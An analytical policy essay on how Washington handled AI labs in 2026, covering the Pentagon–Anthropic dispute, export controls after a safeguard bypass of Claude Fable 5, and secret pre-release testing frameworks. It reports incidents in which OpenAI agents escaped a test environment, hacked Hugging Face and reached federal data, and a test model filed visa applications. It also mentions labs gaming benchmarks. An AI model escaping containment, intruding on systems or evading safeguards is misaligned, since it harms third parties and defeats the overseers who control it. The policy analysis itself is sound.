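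The America First Policy Institute makes a more limited version of the case. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the DC Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to an essential supplier staying in the military's systems while reserving control over lawful uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what they can rely on.

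Anthropic replied that it had never claimed the power to make military decisions. Amodei wrote that those belong to the Pentagon, and that the company had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. The Pentagon disputed this, and Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation when talking to another contractor. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it. Anthropic also presented its limits as knowledge about its own product. Engineers who test a model learn where it fails, and they can warn about those failures without making military decisions, just as a manufacturer can warn against using a part beyond its rated load.

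That comparison works better for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. Claude may be capable of sorting through Americans' personal data, and Anthropic's objection there is mostly about what a government should be allowed to do. The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected officials should decide that, but Anthropic also has a fair point that Congress has not yet done so, and "all lawful uses" leaves the decision to the agency that wants the access.

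Anthropic's terms give it a veto over what the military can do only if the Pentagon can't get the same capability elsewhere, and Hegseth said that he had many other vendors. The argument that Anthropic has a veto is therefore strongest if the Pentagon depended heavily on the company, which is also when critics would expect the Pentagon to treat it gently.

### Leverage without a safety rule

The US government relied on Claude for classified work, yet it threatened Anthropic, denounced it in public and tried to cut it off from a large part of the American economy. The dispute is evidence that a military customer will not automatically protect its AI supplier.

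One possible explanation is that Hegseth did not think the Pentagon depended on Claude. He may have believed what he said about other vendors, and six months of continued service reduced the immediate disruption of a break. Dependence can restrain officials only if they notice it, so if he underestimated how hard Claude would be to remove, the case shows that officials can misjudge their dependence but is weaker evidence of how they act when they recognise it.

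The dispute was over Anthropic's usage restrictions, not a safety rule. The Pentagon used its leverage to try to remove the bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons. No regulator was trying to make Anthropic test its models or report accidents. The optimists are right that the state can threaten a lab with far more than the loss of a contract, but their argument also depends on the state using that power to limit harm. The Pentagon would say that it did, because a model that refuses an order in battle can get soldiers killed. But that is a danger to the military's own operations, and Anthropic was worried about the risks to outsiders. Dropping the bans would have removed a private limit without replacing it with a public one.

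Critics could argue that dependence caused the Pentagon's hostility to Anthropic's terms, because a military that builds its work around a product wants as few limits on it as possible, whether from the supplier or a regulator. This may well be true of rules about how soldiers use AI, but it is less obvious for a rule that requires labs to test models before release. Such a rule could delay a purchase but would not restrict how commanders use the model. The Pentagon's anger at Anthropic's terms is therefore poor evidence of how it would react to a testing law.

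Politics and personal animosity also played a part. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth accused its leaders of arrogance and betrayal. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei blamed the company's treatment partly on its failure to support Trump and partly on its support for AI regulation. The DC Circuit majority rejected the idea that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for favoring regulation, and Lin based her finding of retaliation on the company's public criticism of the Pentagon's position. If Amodei were right, labs would learn from the dispute that supporting safety rules can lose them government business. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that the penalties could discourage experts from discussing the technology's risks openly.

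The government's interest in Mythos fits the critics' theory better than the February orders do. Within weeks of the blacklisting, Anthropic had something new that agencies wanted, and parts of the government became friendlier. But Lin's March order had lifted most of the ban by then, so those agencies may only have been doing what the law again allowed. The Pentagon kept fighting in court to preserve the designation.

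If the DC Circuit's ruling stands, later defense secretaries will also be able to exclude a lab for refusing a contract term. Hegseth used this power to demand fewer restrictions, but a later secretary could, in principle, use it to demand more, for example by making safety testing a contract term.

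## How Washington responded to safety failures at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over contract terms when the Commerce Department acted against the company on safety grounds in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic launched its newest models, the department restricted who could use them, and Anthropic took them offline worldwide. In July, AI agents that OpenAI, a Pentagon supplier, was testing broke into another company's servers. OpenAI received no similar order, and by early August federal agencies could use its latest models.

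Critics who think military customers shield their suppliers would expect roughly this pattern. The two labs sell similar products and the same administration dealt with both within weeks, so the comparison is better than most. But the failures differed in kind, and the government scrutinised OpenAI more than this summary shows.

### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model that, according to the company, finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for general use, with extra safeguards to stop it from helping attackers. The US government helped test those safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US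 government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, after officials learned of Amazon's report, Anthropic received an order barring foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not quickly tell which of its users were American, so it shut off both models for everyone.

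Anthropic obeyed, but complained that the order gave no specific details of the danger. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It also named eight models, two of them from OpenAI, that could write the same exploit code. Anthropic argued that nobody could release a new model if Washington held every lab to this standard. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that set out a fair and transparent process.

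Anthropic had an incentive to play the problem down. Its comparison with other models also leaves out the fact that Fable 5's safeguards were holding back the abilities of Mythos 5, which weaker models do not have. Officials could reasonably have worried that a small gap in those safeguards might lead to a larger one. Anthropic says that Amazon's technique never reached those abilities, but the Commerce Department had at most three days to find that out. A short pause was defensible given what officials knew, but it is harder to say whether it needed to last 18 days.

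### The "is-informed" letter

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, in which it privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain dealings. The duty begins once the company has been told. Export rules normally apply to published categories of goods, software and technology, and companies check whether their products fall into one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly often to American makers of chips and chip equipment, usually about particular customers in China. The letters often precede a public rule.

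The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter to Anthropic. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

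Lawyers doubted that these powers were broad enough. The 2018 law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify any such item for Anthropic's models. A Biden-era rule had covered model weights, the numbers a lab produces by training a model, but the department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology.

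It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A customer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never receives the software. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau advised companies that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which implies that the bureau lacked that power.

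The order also covered more people than the security concern seemed to justify. Mayer Brown thinks public evidence of the models' hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but that worry concerned spies in a few countries, and the order required a licence for every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it, partly on the ground that it exceeded what Congress had authorised.

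The department meant the letter to prevent harm, and Anthropic had to obey it. But it was not quite a safety rule, because it applied to only one company and nobody had published a standard that Fable 5 had failed. Trump had scrapped a Biden-era requirement that labs share safety test results with the government, including results on whether users could bypass a model's safeguards. His executive order of June 2, ten days before the letter, relied on voluntary cooperation. According to Just Security, the department may be left with only private, one-off orders like this one unless the government considers broader safety regulation.

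### How Anthropic got its models back

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of trusted American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use it. Fable 5 stayed offline until Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and users regained access the next day.

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, returned first. Its return was less risky because the government knew who would be using it. But those organisations also wanted it to protect important systems, and the Air Force had reasoned similarly when it made an exception for Boeing's launch from Vandenberg. If the need for Mythos 5 softened the penalty, it benefited Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted.

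Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, at the cost of rejecting more harmless coding requests. It also made four commitments to the government:

- to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards, with Anthropic's engineers working alongside the testers;
- to tell agencies quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse;
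- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to help write a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic is also drafting a scale for rating bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. A bypass would score higher if it gave attackers abilities that existing tools lack, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to turn into a real attack, or was easy for others to discover. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* cites a person familiar with the events who thought an agreed scale might have made the export controls unnecessary.

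It is still unclear which of these steps satisfied the government. Fortune (2026) could not establish what Anthropic had to do for the partial clearance, nor could Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* for the full one. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards that its order had treated as inadequate.

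Trust may have mattered as much as the engineering. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and said that dealing with the company had created a lack of trust. Two weeks of talks seem to have restored some trust, although Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

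The optimists can fairly cite this episode, unlike the Pentagon dispute, as a case of the government using its power over a lab to limit harm to the public. But that power came from export law, not from a military contract. The commitments also conceded less than they appear to, since Anthropic had already let the government test models before release for nearly two years.

### The release of GPT-5.6

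OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, its next generation of models, on June 26, the day Anthropic was partially cleared. OpenAI had already shown officials what the models could do. At the government's request, it released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports that Washington asked OpenAI to limit the release to vetted partners. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step toward wider availability within weeks.

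The wide release came in July, after negotiations with the government. Axios reported that labs in this position dealt with many agencies that sometimes disagreed with one another. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the process very productive and said there were things to improve next time. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, complained of "far too much confusion" in the White House's vetting.

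The White House said that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release the model. Lutnick had been more explicit about Anthropic, writing that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The difference may be mostly legal, since Anthropic needed the government to withdraw a binding order, while OpenAI had only agreed to a request. Still, OpenAI could hardly have treated the request as optional, because a competitor had just lost its main new product overnight.

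### The response to the Hugging Face break-in

Later in July, OpenAI dealt with what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident". Two of its models had left a testing environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. One was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that only a few OpenAI employees used and the company never meant to release, according to Otto (2026) in *OpenAI*.

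The first federal reaction was mild. Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* that the White House was monitoring the incident on July 23. The FBI declined to comment, Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* On August 4 the GPT-5.6 models became available for government work through ChatGPT Enterprise, which was authorised by FedRAMP, the office that reviewed Microsoft's government cloud. Kelley (2026) noted in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that this was only weeks after one of the models took part in the attack. The break-in did not stop federal agencies from getting the models, but the timing does not show whether anyone at FedRAMP considered preventing this.

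State officials moved faster. Fifteen Republican attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records by August 3, as Mack (2026), in *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*, reported, and Alabama's sent a subpoena later that month. (California sued in November, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).)

In late August OpenAI published a technical report and promised to restrict network access during tests, isolate risky projects and alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Work would pause automatically if nobody resolved the problem. OpenAI set these conditions itself, though a regulator might have imposed similar ones.

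On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*). By the end of the month it had notified 100 outside organisations about misbehaviour by its models (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

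Five days after that disclosure, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Associated Press, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*, 2026). The investigation had begun in the summer and could end in civil penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

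On October 14 the FTC sent both labs legal demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The commission also planned to make top AI executives testify. On October 26 it sent demands for testimony to Anthropic's top executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

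At least one federal agency has formally investigated OpenAI, but no federal fine, ban or licensing order against the company over these incidents was publicly known by early December 2026.

At the end of September, OpenAI and other labs accepted a non-binding White House framework that called for more internal oversight and independent audits. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had circulated an early version before AI company heads met Trump, according to Semafor reporting summarised by Duball. If this is accurate, the industry helped write the government's response to the crisis. But a lab could do this without a military contract, so the episode does not show that defense work gave the labs this influence.

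### Anthropic's visa applications

On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them, and an official said no agency systems were compromised (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

The next day, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told all AI companies that they must report and fix such incidents, and described this as a national security obligation. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), the first report of the mandate, linked it to Anthropic's disclosures. The task force did not say how it would enforce the mandate or what would happen to a company that ignored it. A week later, it warned labs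 that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

| Lab and supplier status | Failure | Federal action | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, excluded from Pentagon work | Bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, June | Export controls, which led to a worldwide shutdown | Imposed 3 days after launch, lifted after 18 more |
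| OpenAI, Pentagon supplier | Break-in at Hugging Face, July | White House monitoring, then FTC document demands | About 12 weeks from the White House's first statement to the demands |
| OpenAI, Pentagon supplier | Access to federal data, disclosed September 25 | No separate penalty known; FTC investigation already open | FTC confirmed the investigation after 5 days |
| Anthropic, excluded from Pentagon work | Visa applications, disclosed October 8 | Reporting mandate for all labs | 1 day |

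### Did the Pentagon's business protect OpenAI?

The table offers critics some evidence. The Fable 5 bypass brought the harshest response, although nobody has shown that it hurt anyone. OpenAI's models, by contrast, broke into a real company and were later found to have accessed federal data. The administration had also disclosed no special concern about the bypass that would explain why it treated Anthropic so differently from other labs. Soon after the June order, Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic because of the Pentagon's blacklisting.

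However, Anthropic's model was on sale, while the main model involved in OpenAI's break-in was internal. Anthropic described the June order as the recall of a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Withdrawing that model immediately removed whatever danger it posed. A similar order against OpenAI's internal model would have affected only a handful of employees. To prevent another break-in, the government would have had to regulate how OpenAI ran its tests, which no federal rule did. This distinction is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved in the break-in but belonged to a family of models that OpenAI was selling, so the government could at least have delayed buying it.

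Export law also fits the Anthropic case better. The stated danger was that foreigners might use Fable 5 to obtain hacking abilities, and a licence requirement for foreign users at least addresses that. The Hugging Face break-in involved no foreign user, so an export order would not have prevented it. The FTC's powers over unfair or deceptive conduct were more relevant, but they work slowly because lawyers must collect documents and testimony before bringing a case. The choice of law therefore explains some of the difference in speed, although a government willing to stretch export law for Anthropic could have looked for another law to stretch for OpenAI.

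The government's feud with Anthropic is a simpler explanation for its harsh treatment of the lab in June. The official who complained of "recklessness" was describing a bad relationship, and relations had been bad since at least February. This explanation is easy to confuse with the supplier theory because Anthropic had also lost its Pentagon business over the feud. But a grudge against Anthropic would not show that officials protected OpenAI. They may have treated OpenAI as they would any lab on ordinary terms with the government, while the critics' theory requires that they treated it more gently than that.

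The feud only partly explains Washington's response. If hostility had determined the outcome, the Commerce Department would have had little reason to restore Mythos 5 within two weeks and Fable 5 within three. Officials wanted a problem fixed, or at least wanted to be seen getting it fixed, and they stopped once Anthropic cooperated.

The order of events also matters, because by July both sides had learned from the Fable 5 shutdown. Labs knew that the government might pull a model from the market, so OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials in advance and accepted a limited release. Officials had seen a hastily written order cut off American users it did not cover and lead to a lawsuit, which may have made them more reluctant to issue another one against any lab. If OpenAI had launched first and Anthropic second, their experiences might have been partly reversed.

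The October mandate is the hardest item to explain without assuming some government bias. OpenAI had disclosed its agents' access to Census Bureau and SEC data two weeks before Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, which look less serious. Yet Anthropic's case led to the task force's first "action", as *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls it, and the task force described Anthropic's use of government systems as "fraudulent". However, the task force was new, and OpenAI's disclosure may have come too early for it to act on. Several labs had also had incidents by then, so any further one might have been enough to prompt action. The mandate also applied equally to OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes it less likely that the government was protecting a favoured supplier.

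### The scrutiny OpenAI faced

The handling of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence against the idea that the Pentagon's business protected OpenAI. The government asked OpenAI, a military supplier, to withhold its most advanced product from most customers, even before the Hugging Face break-in gave officials a specific failure to cite. OpenAI agreed and negotiated with officials before the wide release. A government afraid of upsetting a supplier would have been more likely to let the release go ahead.

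The GPT-5.6 release is evidence against the claim that military suppliers escape scrutiny altogether, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if a regulator wanted to take a model away from the military for six months. The delay lasted weeks, and the government could still approve early users. In the worked example's terms, it was a mild rule, which even a heavily dependent Pentagon could accept.

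Officials treated the two labs alike on other occasions. In September the White House reportedly asked both to withhold new models from British government testers until it had taken steps to secure American systems (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). The FTC demanded documents from both on the same day. Capelouto and Gold (*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, 2026) reported that the commission's investigation began earlier in the year, so it was not simply a reaction to the embarrassment over federal websites.

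The Commerce Department issued the export order, the White House handled the July incident in public, and the FTC opened the investigation. OpenAI's military work could have protected it only if the Pentagon had lobbied one of them or if officials there had held back out of concern for the military. No evidence of either has come to light, but the OpenAI incidents are only months old. Defense secretaries wrote letters in the Bell System cases, and much of that correspondence took years to become public.

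The Pentagon's dependence on OpenAI may not have been strong enough to discourage regulation. The Pentagon had signed up several labs for classified work in May, so it had alternatives, at least formally. Most penalties would not have interrupted its supply either. The FTC could fine OpenAI heavily without shutting off any military system, and a company with OpenAI's revenue would be unlikely to give up government work over a fine. Supplier dependence better explains why there was no shutdown order than why there was no fine, and the slow pace of FTC investigations adequately explains the lack of a fine.

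Supplying the Pentagon may have protected OpenAI, but this evidence supports that claim only weakly. The labs also differed in their product, their relations with the administration, the law that applied and the order in which they got into trouble, and two companies are too few to separate these effects. Google would be a useful third case because it supplies the Pentagon and has had no comparable public feud with it. If Amazon's researchers found a similar bypass in a Gemini model, the government's response would help to show whether its response in June was specific to Anthropic.

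The FTC's investigation could provide a fairer test sooner, because one agency is applying the same law to both labs. A penalty for Anthropic alone would be weak evidence for the critics' theory, since a grudge against Anthropic could explain it as well as protection for OpenAI could. A heavy penalty for OpenAI would be stronger evidence against the theory, which makes that result least likely.

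## Government testing of frontier models before release

Federal officials had access to GPT-5.6 before most of OpenAI's customers did. People who favor closer ties between labs and the state expect early access to produce better rules. It can do so only if the testers are good enough to find problems and their findings reach someone who can act on them.

### CAISI's agreements with the labs

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it. In August 2024 it announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it has since renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026.

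The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release and do related research. Developers may also hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. These versions are valuable because they help show what an attacker could do with a model after getting past its refusals, while testing the finished product mostly shows what the model refuses to do.

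CAISI cannot block a release, and it has little money. Its operating budget is $15 million a year. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million to carry out its duties under Trump's AI action plan. The yearly ceiling on the Pentagon's 2025 contract with Anthropic was more than six times CAISI's budget. Expertise is also scarce. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Axios that fewer than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government.

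CAISI's leadership has also been unsettled. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out as director after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. His successor, Chris Fall, had only just started when CAISI announced the May agreements.

### Why the administration turned to testing

Until the spring of 2026, the administration had put fast innovation ahead of safeguards, largely to beat China. That changed after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and withheld it from the public. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes growing concern that models like Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

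In the earlier worked example's terms, Mythos raised both H, the harm a safety rule might avoid, and V, the capability's value to agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA).

By early May the White House was considering a formal federal role in vetting all new models. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), a working group of technology executives and officials would have designed the process, and the White House had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on its early plans. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to models but no power to stop their release.

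Trump was due to sign an executive order on May 21 but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). An earlier draft had reportedly given the government 90 days to review a model, but the order he signed on June 2 allowed up to 30 days.

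This comes fairly close to capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, since industry figures apparently lobbied the president directly by phone and the order then got weaker. But nobody has published what the callers said, and Trump had disliked AI regulation long before the calls. There is also no sign that they mentioned the military's need for the labs' products, and any company with access to the president could have made the same calls. Even the weaker order went further than the administration's policy a few months earlier.

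### Executive Order 14409

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) 60 days to design the reviews. The order required them to consult several other officials, including the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, but it did not mention CAISI itself.

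The three departments had to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and setting the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. The wording is slightly unclear about whether the director sets the threshold, applies it to each model, or both, but no other official has the final say.

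They also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order's text, this period ends when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, although press accounts often describe it as 30 days before public release.

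The order classifies only the benchmarking process. It is silent on what happens if officials find something dangerous.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite this part of the order as a source of licensing power, but another clause leaves their existing legal powers alone, so the government could still hold up a release. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export law, to require a licence for Anthropic's newest models. Since then, any lab deciding whether to volunteer has had to consider what might happen if it doesn't.

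The order made CAISI less central to testing. A person familiar with the matter told Axios for *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) that CAISI had been told to take down its announcement of the May agreements soon after posting it, while the White House worked on the order. In June, administration officials reportedly also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. The White House responded that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

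### The NSA as user and evaluator

The order put the NSA in charge of deciding which models are dangerous enough to review. The NSA also has more use than almost any other agency for a model that is good at hacking, because it spies on foreign communications, breaks into foreign computer networks and helps protect America's most sensitive systems.

An agency that hopes to use a model has reason to want it finished soon and at full strength. It may also have reason to keep quiet about what it learns, because a software flaw is useful for spying only until somebody fixes it. The order requires the Treasury to consult the NSA in running GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse launched in July that checks software flaws and coordinates the fixes. It also directs officials to help agencies and operators of critical infrastructure get covered models where appropriate, so the government is helping to distribute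 the products it reviews.

Reviewers must judge whether a model could break into a well-defended network, and few civilian offices have people who can. The NSA has such people, and it would have to deal with the consequences if China's hackers got hold of such a model. This could make it a stricter reviewer than a civilian agency that had never used such models. It would probably be strict about foreign access and more relaxed about the government's own use.

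The NSA's narrow remit may be a bigger problem than its conflict of interest. The benchmark covers cyber capabilities, so even if the NSA's director applied the order correctly, a model could pass while being dangerously helpful to someone making a biological weapon.

Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI, "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). A civilian office could still borrow the NSA's experts for cyber tests. There is no public evidence that the NSA has softened an assessment to get a model sooner, but the benchmark is classified and the results are unpublished, so outsiders would probably not know if it had.

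### The August framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On August 4, Semafor reported that the three labs and Meta had not yet seen the framework's details. Both accounts can be right if the three labs commented on an early draft but were still waiting for the final text.

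Officials presented it at a White House meeting that day. Attendees included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies, according to Forlini (2026) in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Nolan writes that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

Giving feedback on a draft is different from writing it, and agencies routinely consult the companies they regulate, but they normally let others comment too. When the EPA proposed its perchlorate limits, environmental groups could read the proposal and file public objections. In this case, the companies under review saw a draft that their critics did not see, and outsiders can't tell which of the labs' suggestions the White House accepted.

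The known details of the framework come from leaks, mainly to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models, which users can access only through the company, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the lab would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the model. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, not early versions.

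The preference for nearly finished models means that a pre-release review would probably not have covered the internal research model OpenAI was testing when the Hugging Face break-in happened. Limiting employees' access could reduce the risk from internal use, but only for up to 30 days and only for models a company chooses to submit.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, are exempt from testing. Mitchell reported in *SCOOP* (2026) that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering including them. The exemption covers the Chinese open models that worry US officials, though Chinese labs would be unlikely to volunteer for NSA review anyway.

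### The argument over secrecy

The White House decided not to publish the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House did not answer when Semafor asked for a reason.

A Semafor column argued that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, and that the practical point of the reviews is to give the government early knowledge of what new models can do. That knowledge could help with both cyberattack and defense, so a government would want to keep it private. Secrecy also has ordinary uses in testing. A lab that knew the exact benchmark could train a model to score below the threshold, and companies would be reluctant to hand over unreleased products without a promise of confidentiality.

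These are decent reasons to hide test questions, results and trade secrets, but they hardly apply to the basic procedure. Knowing who runs a hacking test, how partners get early access or how to appeal would not help a lab cheat on the test. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) makes roughly this distinction. Its 28 signatories, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, accept that the government may need to withhold some portions of the framework, but want it to publish the standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

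The letter also warns that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture. Nolan reports that some smaller and open-source labs have a similar worry, fearing that customers will come to prefer closed models that look government-approved. Companies that officials did not brief may also stay out of the reviews because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. But exemption spares smaller labs the cost and delay of a review, so some may gain from it.

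If the smaller labs are right, the framework could combine two kinds of capture. Large labs would face only a weak, voluntary check, as in corrosive capture, and that check would give them an advantage over newcomers, as in Stigler's theory.

Some critics think the scheme gives the government too much power. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank that signed the letter, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The Cato Institute (2026) objected that its criteria and reasoning are hidden. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that sued for the records on September 1, argues in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) that the executive branch is deciding, without any apparent authority from Congress, which companies may release advanced models.

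The claim that the labs wrote themselves an empty rule is hard to reconcile with the claim that the White House has imposed a licensing system on them. How strictly officials treat a lab probably depends on the lab. With broad discretion and no published standard, they can be lenient or harsh depending on whether they like the company, and outsiders would struggle to prove either. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute pointed out that the public can neither judge the benchmarks nor see who is shaping the framework.

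As of September 10, the White House had not published its framework for testing AI models, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, the White House issued an incident-reporting mandate following a company's own disclosure rather than a discovery by government testers.

### What the tests have changed

The best way to judge the argument from technical insight is to look for models whose release changed because of what officials learned from testing them.

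| Model | Government access before release | What changed | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Helped test the safeguards | Withdrawn three days after launch | A bypass found by Amazon |
| GPT-5.6, June and July 2026 | OpenAI showed officials what it could do | Limited release first, at the government's request | Not public |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, July 2026 | Google made it available | No change known | None known |
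| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Voluntary review | Development slowed and safeguards strengthened | OpenAI's own evaluations |

CAISI also has one clear success with a product already on the market. In 2025 it found two security flaws that OpenAI had missed in ChatGPT Agent, its product that carries out tasks for users. CAISI built an attack that got past the product's protections about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). This is the outcome the optimists would hope for, but the repair was easy and OpenAI had every reason to make it, so the case doesn't show what would happen if CAISI found a problem that would take months to fix.

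Fable 5 is the hardest case for the optimists. No tester finds everything, but the export order followed a private company's report rather than any known finding by government testers.

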